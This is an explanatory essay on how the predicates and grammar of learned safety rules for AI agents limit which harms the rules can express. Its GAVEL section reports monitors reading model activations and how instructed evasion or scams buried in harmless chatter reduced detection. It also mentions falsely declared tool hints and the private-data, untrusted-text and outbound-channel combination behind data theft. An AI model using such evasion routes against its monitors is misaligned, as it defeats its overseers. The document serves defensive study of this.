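# How the Grammar of Learned Constraint Rules Limits Which Harms They Can Express

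## What it means for a rule language to express a harm

A constraint rule specifies what an AI agent must not do, in a form that a computer can check and a person can read. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to do things such as run code, send messages or steer a robot. A typical constraint rule is "Refuse to send confidential data to anyone outside the company." Engineers have written most constraint rules by hand, whereas a program produces a learned constraint rule by searching for one that fits a collection of examples.

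That program searches only a limited set of rules. Before it starts, someone decides which facts a rule may mention (whether the recipient works for the company, for instance) and how a rule may combine them. If no permitted combination of those facts identifies a certain harm, the learned rules will miss that harm however many examples the program receives. One can often work out before any learning takes place which harms the rules will miss.

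### Where learned rules come from

Some learners start from demonstrations, which are records of an expert doing a task while respecting unwritten restrictions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the usual procedure in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an agent on a grid. The agent plans the shortest route to its goal and compares it with the expert's route. If its route crosses a region that the expert avoided, it marks that region as forbidden and plans again, repeating this until the two routes match. But an expert may avoid a place either because it is forbidden or because nothing there is worth a visit, so different combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods of this kind therefore assume that the learner already knows the goal.

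Many such methods produce a numerical cost function, but *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) produces a formula. In the paper's simplest example, an agent crosses a square from one corner to the opposite one, and the experts steer around a prohibited block. The method encloses the experts' positions in rectangles and describes everything outside the rectangles as an "or" of six conditions on the two coordinates. It then drops the conditions that an agent in training hardly ever violates. The one remaining condition is that *x* lies between 0.1 and 0.7 and *y* is above 0.3.

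Other learners work from records of an agent's activity, each with a verdict. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 291 of them, 191 from an agent that runs Python code and 100 from a simulated household robot. Each record is labeled safe or unsafe as a whole, because a reviewer can often tell that a session went wrong but not which action was to blame. A typical *AutoSpec* rule blocks a destructive file command unless the target is a temporary file. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) learns from allow-or-refuse feedback that arrives while the agent is already in use. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system where a language model drafts the rules. Successful attacks reveal missing conditions, ordinary tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and an administrator reviews each draft before it takes effect.

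The same examples could train a neural classifier to sort actions into safe and unsafe without any rules. But people who deploy agents have practical reasons to prefer rules. Nguyen and colleagues argue that because many of an agent's actions are irreversible, the decision to permit them should be consistent and open to audit. People can also repair a rule. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to compare learned rules with the verdicts of a language model that had seen labelled examples. The practitioners rated the rules 4.83 on a five-point scale for ease of modification and the language model 2.73. The scores for ease of understanding were closer, at 4.97 for the rules and 3.45 for the language model.

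### An assistant, and some definitions

Take as a running example an assistant that reads its user's email, sends email and transfers money from the user's account.

A *run*, or trace, is the recorded sequence of the assistant's states, observations and actions from start to end. For example, the assistant opens a message, reads the attached invoice, transfers 400 pounds and sends a confirmation. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no fact that a rule can use, such as "the recipient is on the approved list" or "the amount exceeds 1,000 pounds". The *vocabulary* is the set of all available predicates. In Ma and colleagues' system, the vocabulary has 16 to 24 predicates, depending on the domain. Each predicate is a small piece of code that returns true or false for one event in a run.

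The *grammar* defines how predicates can combine into rules and sets any limit on a rule's size. Nguyen and colleagues permit only "and", so a rule lists conditions on the fields of a fixed form (actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context, tool) and fires when all the conditions hold. A *rule language* consists of a vocabulary, a grammar and the meaning given to each rule.

A rule language is defined by how its rules are interpreted as well as how they are written, so the same clause can forbid different scripts in two languages. One clause in Ma and colleagues' paper joins "reads credentials" and "contacts an external host". By their definition, both facts must hold at the same step of the run, but in their worked example the clause catches a script in which they hold at different steps. A script that reads a password at step two and contacts an unknown server at step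 five is therefore permitted under the definition but forbidden under the reading used in the example.

Here, a harm is the set of all behaviours that count as harmful. A behaviour is normally one run. Some harms appear only when several runs are compared, as *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) showed for policies on secure information flow. For these harms, a behaviour is a set of runs. A harm is *expressible* in a rule language if some rule in the language is true of exactly the harmful behaviours. The rule "never send email", for example, does not express the harm of leaking information by email, because it catches all legitimate emails along with the leaks. If a system has several rules and blocks whatever matches any of them, the collection counts as one rule that joins them with "or".

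### The test by indistinguishable pairs

To show that a harm is expressible, one writes down the rule. To show that it is not, one has to rule out every rule in the language, and there may be infinitely many. Two well-chosen behaviours are enough. Call them an *indistinguishable pair* if one is harmful, the other is not, and every rule of the language gives the same verdict on both. A language with such a pair cannot express the harm:

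1. Suppose a rule *r* expresses the harm. Let *a* be the harmful behaviour in the pair and *b* the harmless one.
2. Then *r* is true of *a* and false of *b*.
3. But every rule in the language, *r* included, gives *a* and *b* the same verdict, so there is no such *r*.

Nguyen and colleagues contrast sending a project file to an authorised manager, which may be fine, with sending the same file to an outsider, which may break the company's policy. Suppose the vocabulary for the assistant's rules has predicates for the type of action and the sensitivity of the attachment, but none for the recipient. The assistant emails the confidential payroll file to the head of finance in one run and to a stranger in another, with everything else the same. Every predicate has the same value in both runs, so any rule built from those predicates will either block both emails or allow both, whether the grammar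 permits only "and" or something far richer. The proof does not depend on data, so a million more labelled emails would not help a learner separate the two. Adding the predicate "the recipient is outside the company" would allow a rule to distinguish them.

The absence of an indistinguishable pair does not prove that a grammar can express a harm. Suppose a transfer is harmful if the amount exceeds 1,000 pounds or the payee is new, and suppose the grammar permits only a single "and" of conditions. For any harmful transfer and any harmless one, some rule separates the two, so no indistinguishable pair exists. But no single "and" covers exactly the three harmful kinds of transfer (large, new payee, both). A grammar that allows "and", "or" and "not" without any limit on size removes this obstacle for a harm that depends only on the facts about a single action. A rule can then describe each harmful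 combination of facts with an "and" and join the descriptions with "or", a form called disjunctive normal form. Such a rule can be very long. With 24 predicates there are 2²⁴ combinations, almost 17 million, and a person cannot read a rule that lists even a small part of them.

### Why a learner needs a restricted language

A rule language should not simply be as rich as possible, because a learner needs some restriction or preference to generalise. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, explained why in a technical report of May 1980, *The need for biases in learning generalizations*. By bias he meant any ground for choosing one generalisation over another apart from "strict consistency with the instances", as quoted by Gordon and desJardins. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) states that a learner without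 bias classifies cases it has not seen no better than by random guessing.

Suppose an assistant checks three facts about each outgoing email: whether the attachment is confidential, whether the recipient is outside the company, and whether the user has confirmed the message. These facts distinguish eight kinds of email. A harm could be any set of these kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible harms. If the learner sees labels for five of the eight kinds, eight possible harms agree with all five labels. For each unlabeled kind, four of those harms include it and four leave it out, so the examples give no reason to classify it as harmful or harmless.

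Now suppose the grammar permits only a single "and" of these facts or their negations. Each fact can appear, appear negated or be left out, so there are 3³ = 27 rules. Suppose also that the five labels mark confidential files sent to outsiders as harmful, with or without confirmation, and the other three kinds of unconfirmed email as safe. The only one of the 27 rules that fits is "the attachment is confidential and the recipient is outside the company". This rule classes the three unlabelled kinds as safe. The learner could generalise to them only because the grammar had excluded the other seven candidates. If one of those seven was the true harm, the learner has returned a wrong rule that agrees with every example it saw.

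In inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that infers logical rules from examples and background facts, such restrictions are called *language bias*. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, describe it as a set of limits on candidate rules, such as how many variables or conditions a rule may have. The most common device is the mode declaration, which states which predicates may appear in a rule, how often, and with what types of argument. A declaration for "parent" might allow two uses per rule, since a person has at most two parents. A bias that is too weak makes the search intractable, but one that is too strong may exclude the right answer. Their example is a learner that must find a program to return the last item of a list. If the user leaves the predicate for "the rest of the list after its first item" out of the vocabulary, most systems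 cannot find the program. Even if the user supplies every predicate, a system cannot find a program that works for lists of every length when the grammar forbids rules that refer back to themselves.

Utgoff and Mitchell had already considered how to repair such gaps. Their program learns when a certain method solves an integral. In its examples, the method succeeds on the fifth and seventh powers of the cosine and fails on another power, and no description in the program's language fits all three. One repair is to add the expression "5 or 7", which fits the examples but wrongly excludes the ninth power. A better repair is to add the term "odd integer", which they derive by analysing why the method works. They doubted that combining existing terms would ever yield radically new ones.

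Experts have traditionally written the language bias by hand. Yang, Wu and Yue (2025), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, use language models instead. One model proposes predicates and limits on rule size from sample texts, and another criticises the proposal, for up to five rounds. This saves expert labour, but the language is still set before the search for rules begins, and the check for missing crucial concepts relies on the critic model's own judgement.

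### Four different failures

A learned rule may fail to prevent a harm because of the language it is written in or for other reasons, and these causes need different remedies.

The harm may be impossible to state in the rule language, as in the case of the payroll file and the missing recipient. The only fix is then to change the language.

A learner can also fail to find a good rule that its language can express. Ma and colleagues ran two versions of their system on the code-execution records, removing from one the component that picks out promising predicates. Both versions had the same predicates and the same ways of editing a rule, so the weakened version could express any rule the full version found. They measured F1, which combines the share of unsafe runs caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and equals 1 for a perfect rule. On the records used for learning, the full version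 scored 0.98 and the weakened one 0.20. In a separate test on fresh records, the full version missed none of the 38 unsafe runs and the weakened version missed 26.

These two failures look alike because both leave examples that the rules get wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors remaining after learning show where a new predicate would help, but in their own experiment the weakened version also stopped with many errors and needed no new predicate. Utgoff and Mitchell set a stricter standard by requiring proof that no description in the language fits all the examples. An indistinguishable pair among the labelled runs is such a proof. A computer can look for the simplest kind of pair by checking whether a safe run and an unsafe run have the same predicate values at every step. However, one mistaken label can create a false pair.

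A learner may also find the right rule but lack the facts needed to apply it when the agent acts. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, a small language model reads each raw event and fills in the fields of the form, writing "unknown" where the event doesn't provide the answer. Suppose the assistant is about to send a confidential file to a private address that could belong to a colleague or a stranger. The rule against sending such files to outsiders is correct, but it can't be applied because the recipient's status is unknown. Better records, perhaps a staff directory, would help. If a field is unknown in every run, the effect is much the same as leaving it out of the vocabulary.

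A machine can apply a rule correctly while people take the rule to mean something else. Nguyen and colleagues' language has a "not in" operator and treats "unknown" as an ordinary value. A rule that allows an email when the data's sensitivity is "not in {confidential}" therefore also allows it when the sensitivity is unknown, unless the rule's author adds "unknown" to the excluded values. A manager who approves the rule thinking it covers only files known to be harmless has approved more than they intended. Practitioners in Ma and colleagues' study gave the rules high marks for ease of understanding, but this doesn't rule out such mistakes, because they rated how clear the rules seemed and nobody scored whether they had read them correctly.

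## Which facts a rule can mention

In the payroll example, no rule could describe the leak because the vocabulary lacked one predicate. Any vocabulary can have such a gap, and a richer grammar does not fill it, even one with operators for time or counting.

### Why a richer grammar cannot supply a missing fact

Suppose the vocabulary has *k* predicates. Their values in a situation *s* form a string of *k* zeros and ones, written φ(*s*). Machine-learning researchers call φ a *feature map*. A rule's verdict depends on the situation only through φ(*s*), so it has the form *g*(φ(*s*)), where *g* is a function the grammar can build. If φ(*a*) = φ(*b*) for a harmful situation *a* and a harmless situation *b*, then *g*(φ(*a*)) = *g*(φ(*b*)) for every *g*. In that case *a* and *b* are an indistinguishable pair, and no grammar using these predicates can express the harm.

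The same argument applies to whole runs. Applying φ at each step turns a run into a sequence of strings, and operators such as "always", "until" or "at least three times" work on that sequence, so two runs with the same sequence get the same verdict. The argument also covers rules that compare several runs, because those rules work on sets of such sequences.

However, two actions can look the same when they happen even if the earlier steps in their runs differ. Suppose that in two runs the assistant emails a confidential file to a private address. The vocabulary has no predicate for the recipient's employer, but it has one for "the assistant has just found this address in the staff directory". If that predicate was true three steps earlier in one run and never true in the other, a grammar with an operator for the past can distinguish the two runs. The operator helps only because the vocabulary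 includes a predicate for a relevant fact at another step.

For single actions, *k* predicates sort the possible actions into at most 2^*k* groups, each containing actions with the same predicate values. If the grammar has "and", "or" and "not" and doesn't limit the size of rules, a rule can express exactly those harms that consist of whole groups. If a harm includes only part of a group, every rule will misclassify some actions. For example, if 100 emails have the same predicate values and 30 of them are leaks, a rule can either block all 100, including 70 harmless emails, or allow all 100, including the 30 leaks. Any rule therefore makes at least 30 errors in that group, regardless of how much training is done.

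An extra predicate can split the group, but it also increases the number of possible harms the learner must choose among. A fourth fact about each email would raise that number from 256 to 65,536, because each new predicate squares it. The learner then needs more labelled examples or a more restrictive grammar.

### The assistant's vocabulary, one step at a time

Suppose at first that rules for the assistant can mention only the names of its tools: read email, send email, transfer money. The user can forbid transfers altogether. If rules can also specify the order of actions, the user can forbid sending any email after reading the inbox. But a payment of 40 pounds to the electricity company and a payment of 4,000 pounds to a fraudster both appear as "transfer money", so a rule against fraud cannot use the amount or the recipient to distinguish them.

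A grammar can also let rules mention each call's arguments, which are the values the assistant passes to the tool, such as the amount, account number, recipient's address or name of the attached file. A rule can then forbid transfers above 1,000 pounds or emails to a particular address. Suppose the assistant sends the payroll file to a contractor's private address in March, while she is running the payroll, and makes an identical call in June, after her contract has ended. Only the June call is a leak, but a rule based only on the tool and its arguments can't forbid it without also forbidding the March call.

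To separate them, the vocabulary needs a fact about the recipient that comes from outside the call, such as "the recipient currently works for the company", looked up in a staff list. A rule can then forbid sending confidential files to outsiders. That rule still doesn't protect the payroll file from the head of sales, who works for the company but shouldn't see salaries. If a rule can mention only that the file is confidential and that the recipient is an employee, it can't distinguish the head of sales from the head of finance. The vocabulary also needs a predicate that relates the recipient to the file, such as "this recipient has permission to see this file".

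### Predicates written by hand or declared by a tool

*Inductive logic programming at 30* notes that writing predicates by hand can be difficult and expensive. A hand-written predicate can also cover less than its name suggests. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a script steals credentials and sends them out by launching a separate program, so the predicate for network calls is false for that script. In another, the predicate for destructive commands misses files deleted through a different Python function. The learner repairs both rules that use these predicates, but only because the library already contains other predicates that fit the missed cases.

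The test data also favor the vocabulary somewhat, because a language model wrote the 100 harmless code-execution records and was told to imitate dangerous operations while avoiding the security predicates. The learned rules' high scores are therefore weak evidence that the same predicates would separate safe from unsafe code in ordinary use.

Facts are easier to get from a tool's schema, the machine-readable description of its name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, lets a tool's provider add four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside a closed domain. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own review of these hints, explains that a tool without them counts as risky on all four.

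These hints describe a tool rather than an individual call, so the payments of 40 and 4,000 pounds again have the same values. Hints can also be false. A provider can declare a tool read-only when it deletes files, so the standard requires applications to distrust hints from any source they don't already trust. A rule that allows read-only tools would allow this one if it relied on the false hint, even though the rule tests the right property.

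The review also points out that whether a tool for searching email is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do. Theft becomes possible when an agent can read private data, receives text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". None of the four hints marks access to private data. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after running into gaps in production. A working group also planned to discuss whether to compute some hints while the agent runs, which could give two calls to the same tool different values.

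### Predicates that a learner invents

Inductive logic programming can learn constraints on behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) extracted a compact set of logical rules from human trajectories in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a traffic simulator. Some inductive logic programming systems can also create new predicates while they learn, which researchers call *predicate invention*.

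*Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) gives the classic example of predicate invention. A learner knows who everyone's mother and father are, and has to define "grandparent". Without invention, it needs four rules: mother's mother, mother's father, father's mother and father's father. With invention, it can create a predicate *inv*, true of anyone's mother or father, which a human reader would recognise as "parent". It can then define a grandparent as an *inv* of an *inv*, which reduces the total number of predicate occurrences from twelve to seven.

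Cropper and Morel call invention *useful* when it gives a smaller solution, as here, and *necessary* when the permitted rules contain no solution without it. A restrictive grammar can make invention necessary. Suppose each rule can chain only two operations, and the task is to drop the first four items of a list using an operation that drops one. The learner has to invent "drop two" and apply it twice.

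However, a predicate defined from existing ones cannot split a group of situations that agree on every existing predicate, because its value is computed from theirs. For example, two situations that agree on "mother" and "father" must also agree on "parent".

Stahl's *Predicate Invention in ILP* presents a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows that any collection of logical statements that a computer program could list, even an infinite one, follows from some finite theory if the theory may use additional predicates. So a learner that invents the right predicates can always find a finite theory. But the theorem concerns how to compress a list in which each example already has its own name. If two emails reach the learner with the same description, it cannot put one on the list and leave the other off.

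Stahl also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a given vocabulary is sufficient for such a finite theory. Learners that search an infinite space of rules therefore have to guess when to invent a new predicate, for example when their rules grow too long. If the space is finite, a learner can try every rule and see whether any fits. But Stahl (1995), in *The Appropriateness of Predicate Invention as Bias Shift Operation in ILP*, proves that in some restricted languages inventing predicates doesn't help when learning fails.

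Invented predicates can also make rules harder to read. An auditor who finds *inv* in a safety rule has to work out its meaning from the definition. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using language models to suggest better names. A good name would save the auditor time, but a plausible wrong one could be worse than *inv* because it would discourage her from checking the definition.

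Some invented predicates add new information. *Theory reconstruction* (2016) mentions Craven and Slattery's system for web pages, which gives a rule learner the outputs of a statistical text classifier as extra predicates. Such a classifier can distinguish pages that the other predicates can't, because it uses words on the page that those predicates don't record.

### GAVEL: predicates read from inside a model

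*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea inside a language model. Its classifier reads the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. The 23 predicates, called *cognitive elements*, describe what the model is doing or discussing. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send something. Others are tasks like building trust, behaviours like threatening or posing as a human, and topics like taxation.

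To build the detector for threats, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write hundreds of short threatening sentences. They told the model they wanted to monitor to revise each sentence while thinking about making threats, and recorded its activations as it wrote. Showing it the sentences without this instruction produced less accurate detectors. They then trained one small neural network on 300 samples per element. It reads five tokens at a time and estimates the probability that each element is present, allowing for several at once.

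An element counts as present if the network has detected it anywhere in a chosen stretch of text, normally the whole conversation so far. Rules join elements with "and", "or" and "not". The rule for tax scams is "threaten and taxation". The rule for phishing (tricking people into giving up information or opening malicious links) is "create content, and either tell someone to click, tell someone to provide something, or mention personal information".

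This design discards order and context. If the model explains a tax return and an hour later writes a villain's threat for the user's novel, the conversation meets the conditions of the tax-scam rule. The rule against election propaganda is "create content and electoral politics", which also describes a neutral guide to polling stations. The wording of a rule can also differ from its formula. The paper's readable version of the phishing rule forbids telling someone to "grant" access, but the formula uses the element for "provide".

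The main test covered nine kinds of misuse, each with 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. On the model Mistral-7B, the rules averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.96, which is the mean of the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones let through. They raised false alarms on at most 2% of the harmless conversations in any category. For comparison, Rozenfeld and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the nine kinds of misuse directly from activations. It averaged 0.92 and raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing. Small predicates joined by rules seem to work better than one broad "phishing" predicate, at least on these data. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations, which probably made the task easier.

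The results were less tidy elsewhere:

- **Ordinary conversations.** The rules raised false alarms on 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues, and on 0.8% from a second collection. If one conversation in 1,000 were a real misuse and the rules caught it, a false-alarm rate of 8.8% would bring about 88 false alarms with it. Only about 1% of alarms would be correct.
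- **Differences between experiments.** For online-shopping scams, the paper gives false-alarm rates of 0%, 4% and 14% in three different comparisons.
- **Outside data.** When an automated tool wrote the elements and rules for existing datasets, the system caught 97% of political-risk examples but only 76% of the phishing examples.
- **Covert advertising.** The system caught 73% of 250 conversations in which a model slipped promotion into medical advice. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, caught 24% by reading the text.
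- **Evasion.** When the researchers instructed the scamming model to avoid detection, the system caught 71% of tax scams and GPT-4 caught 91%. When they buried the scam in harmless chatter instead, the system caught 86% and GPT-4 caught none.

Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get a model to do harm without activating the relevant elements. They expect this to be difficult but leave testing it to future work.

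The feature-map argument also applies to any detector of this kind. A model's activations depend on the text it has received and written. If nothing in that text shows that the contractor's job ended in May, the activations in March and June are the same, and no network trained on them can tell the two emails apart. Detectors inside a model can add facts about how it is behaving, but facts about the contractor have to come from the staff list.

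### Words without a settled boundary

Each harm discussed so far has been a definite set of behaviours, even where the vocabulary couldn't pick it out. But people usually describe harms in ordinary words, and it may be unclear what those words cover. The standard example in legal philosophy is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. H.L.A. Hart argued in 1958 that the rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, describes a visitor who wonders whether a scooter is a vehicle. She considers whether the word covers only things that reach a certain speed, decides that the rule is about dangers to pedestrians, and rides in. A police officer fines her, and a court could agree with the officer.

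Hart came to call this feature of language *open texture*, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains Waismann's claim that however tightly people define an expression, some possible cases remain, perhaps remote ones, where there is no right answer to whether it applies.

A finer vocabulary helps with part of this. The park's managers could replace "vehicle" with "has a motor" and "can exceed 20 kilometres an hour", and it would then be clear whether the rule applied to any given scooter. But someone would still have to choose the figure of 20, because the finer predicates make it possible to draw the line almost anywhere and don't determine where it should go.

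Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, thought that a rule's wording could not settle even the clear cases. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller concluded nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Adding a predicate for "stands on a pedestal" would allow an exception for the truck, but the next unforeseen case may need another predicate.

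A rule against sharing "private" information raises the same difficulty. A courier needs the user's home address and a stranger doesn't, so a predicate for "is delivering something to the user" can separate those cases. But if the assistant tells the user's sister that the user has a doctor's appointment on Tuesday, everyone may know who she is, what the appointment is for and how close she and the user are, and still disagree about whether the assistant did wrong. Until someone decides, the set of harmful behaviours isn't fully defined, so the question of whether a rule can express it exactly has no answer.

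These two problems can look the same to someone maintaining the rules, because both give similar records conflicting labels. One way to tell them apart is to show the reviewers everything known about the case. If they ask for another fact before answering, the vocabulary probably needs a predicate for it. If they want nothing more and still disagree, the user has to choose a policy. Adding predicates at that point mostly gives the learner more ways to fit the reviewers' disagreements. The user could also leave "private" in the rule and have a language model judge each case, but then the model has to decide about the sister.

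## Rule lists and decision sets, and what limits on their size exclude

Once people agree on a vocabulary and on which actions are harmful, the grammar determines which of those harms a rule can describe. Rules in the simplest grammars apply to one action at a time and combine facts about it with "and", "or", "not" and "if-then-else". Most research on learning readable rules uses rule lists, decision trees, disjunctive normal form or decision sets.

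### Four ways to state an exception

Suppose the user wants no transfers unless she has approved them, and the vocabulary has the predicates "transfer" and "approved".

A *rule list* is an ordered chain of if-then-else rules in which the first matching rule decides: "If the action is approved, allow it; else if it is a transfer, block it; else allow it." *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced this grammar and described such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, because the exceptions come first. If the user later adds, just before the final "else", a rule against emailing strangers, approved emails to strangers will still go out, whether or not she meant to exempt them, because the first rule allows every approved action.

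A *decision tree* tests one condition at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a verdict. Here it tests whether the action is a transfer and, if so, whether the user has approved it.

A rule in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), an "or" of "and" conditions, lists forbidden cases. In this example, the only forbidden case is "transfer and not approved". No condition in a DNF can permit an action that another condition forbids, so each prohibition has to contain its own exceptions. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2017) learn rules of this form from data in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification*. The "or" of conditions that Baert, Leroux and Simoens extracted from demonstrations also has this form.

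A *decision set* is an unordered collection of independent if-then rules, each with its own verdict. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) give a case the verdict of the one rule it matches. If it matches no rule, it gets a default verdict, and if it matches several, a tie-breaking function chooses. The pair "block transfers" and "allow approved actions" therefore leaves every approved transfer to the tie-breaker. In their experiments the tie-breaker chose the rule with the higher F1 score on the training data, so whether an approved transfer was blocked would depend on how well each rule had done on other cases. It is safer to write "if transfer and not approved, block". The default or the tie-breaker decided between 14% and 22% of cases in their data. They still prefer sets to lists because a person can read each rule on its own, an advantage their user study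 supports.

With one simple exception, the choice between a rule list and a DNF hardly matters. It matters more when the user permits a transfer in any of ten situations, each with two conditions, such as "the payee is her landlord and the amount is the usual rent". A rule list needs ten "allow" rules, then a rule that blocks all other transfers, and a default. A DNF has to describe the transfers that fit none of the ten situations. Because a transfer can fail to fit each situation in two ways (in the example, wrong payee or wrong amount), the DNF needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forbidden cases with at least ten conditions each.

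### Length, width and support

Without a limit on size, all four grammars can express any harm that depends only on what the vocabulary can describe about a single action. They can't express some of these harms if there is a limit on *length* (the number of rules), *width* (the number of conditions in one rule) or *support* (the share of the examples that a rule has to match).

These limits are tight in practice. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) treats ten rules as a rough upper limit for a list that people can interpret, and its experiments allow at most two conditions per rule.

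*Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) bounds the VC dimension of rule lists, which is the size of the largest set of cases to which the lists can assign every possible pattern of verdicts. For lists of at most *k* rules with at most *z* conditions each, drawn from *d* yes-or-no facts, the VC dimension is at most *kz* log₂(2*ed*/*z*) + 2, where *e* is about 2.718. With 24 predicates and their negations (*d* = 48), ten rules and two conditions per rule, the VC dimension is at most 142. So for any 143 of the millions of kinds of action that these predicates distinguish, there is at least one division into harmful and harmless that no such list can reproduce.

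Rivest compared the grammars at equal width. Every DNF with at most *k* conditions in each "and" becomes a rule list of the same width if each "and" is made a "block" rule and the default is "allow". A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an "and" of several "or" conditions, also becomes a rule list of the same width, because its negation is a DNF of that width and reversing all of a rule list's verdicts negates it. A decision tree that asks at most *k* questions can also be written as a rule list of width *k*, because each path to a "block" verdict is an "and" of at most *k* answers.

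Rule lists of width *k* can also express harms that no DNF or CNF of that width can, provided *k* is smaller than the number of predicates. *Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) identifies a mistake in Rivest's proof of this and proves a stronger result, that some rule lists of width two can be written as a DNF or CNF only if at least one term or clause mentions every predicate.

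Their function can describe a harm, if a slightly contrived one. Suppose the bank applies ten checks to each transfer, and the assistant sometimes runs rehearsals. In live use, a transfer is harmful if it fails any check. In a rehearsal, it is harmful if it passes all ten, because the bank will then send real money. A rule list can state this as follows:

1. Ten rules block a transfer that is live and fails a particular check.
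2. The next rule allows any other live transfer.
3. Ten rules allow a transfer that fails a particular check. Only rehearsals get this far.
4. The default blocks whatever remains.

No rule in the list has more than two conditions, but a DNF needs a forbidden case with eleven: "not live, and passes check 1, and passes check 2", and so on. Without one of the checks, that case would also block harmless rehearsals that fail the check, and without "not live", it would block good live transfers. Rivest's theorem is about width, the number of conditions in a rule, and a list that is narrower than a DNF can still be longer, as it is here, where the list has 22 entries and the DNF has 11 forbidden cases.

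The larger language can even be easier to learn. Rivest gives an efficient algorithm that finds a rule list of width *k* matching all the examples, if there is one. If the learner must find a DNF with a fixed number of "and" conditions, even two, no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Each such DNF is equivalent to some rule list of bounded width, so restricting the learner to the smaller language can make the search harder, even though it helps the learner generalise.

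### Odd numbers and warning signs

Some harms that are easy to describe in English need an enormous number of rules. Suppose *n* switches control a heater, and flipping any one of them turns it on or off, like the upstairs and downstairs switches for a landing light. The harm is leaving the heater on in an empty house. The heater is on when an odd number of switches are up, a function logicians call *parity*.

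Each "and" term in a DNF for this harm must include every switch. If it left one out, flipping that switch would turn the heater on or off without changing the verdict. So each term describes one setting of all the switches. Half of the 2^*n* settings leave the heater on, so the DNF needs 2^(*n*−1) terms. That is 4 for three switches, 512 for ten and 524,288 for twenty.

A rule list also fails to express the harm, however long it is, if each of its rules has fewer than *n* conditions. Its first rule gives the same verdict to two settings that differ only in a switch the rule doesn't mention, and that verdict is wrong for one of them. No two settings are indistinguishable, since they differ in some switch and a rule about that switch separates them. The obstacle is entirely in the grammar, although adding a predicate for "the heater is on" to the vocabulary would remove it, because one condition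 would then be enough.

Thresholds are a more likely problem for the email assistant. Suppose fraud investigators have ten warning signs (a new payee, changed bank details, an urgent tone and so on) and consider a payment harmful if at least three are present. Take a payment with exactly three signs. An "and" that catches it must require all three, or it would also catch a harmless payment with only two. That "and" can't catch a payment with a different set of exactly three signs, so a DNF needs 120 "and"s, one for each way of choosing three signs from ten. In general, "at least *k* of *n*" needs *n*-choose-*k* of them, so "at least 10 of 20" needs 184,756.

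A rule list with at most two conditions per rule can't express the three-sign harm. Whether its first rule requires signs to be present or absent, it leaves at least eight signs unchecked. A payment that matches the rule is harmful if all the unchecked signs are present and harmless if they are all missing, but the rule gives the same verdict either way.

A grammar that can add up points needs only one line, which counts a point for each sign and blocks at three. Angelino and colleagues compare their lists with a scoring rule of this kind, proposed by Goel and colleagues for deciding when police should search someone for a weapon. That rule gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for sights or sounds of criminal activity. But points don't help with the heater, because even with two switches, no choice of weights and threshold picks out only the two settings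 in which exactly one switch is up.

### How CORELS finds a rule list

Finding the best short rule list is NP-hard, so many programs build a list one rule at a time and never find out whether a better one exists. Angelino and colleagues' program, CORELS, finds the best list for its training data and proves that it is the best. It minimises

*R* = (share of training examples that the list gets wrong) + λ*K*,

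where *K* is the number of rules apart from the default. If λ is 0.01, adding a rule costs as much as getting 1% of the examples wrong.

CORELS starts from a set of candidate conditions. On records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, for example, it combined 13 yes-or-no features, such as an age band or a number of earlier offences, into about 122 candidates. It then searches by a method that computer scientists call *branch and bound*:

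1. CORELS starts with an empty list, which gives every example the same verdict, and puts it in a queue.
2. It takes a list from the queue and computes a lower bound: the share of all examples that the list's rules (without the default) already get wrong, plus λ for each rule. Rules added at the end can't correct those errors, because they apply only to examples that the earlier rules didn't match.
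3. If the lower bound is no better than the best score found so far, CORELS discards the list and every longer list that begins with it.
4. Otherwise it scores the list with the default included, updates the best score if necessary, and adds to the queue every list that extends this one by a single rule.

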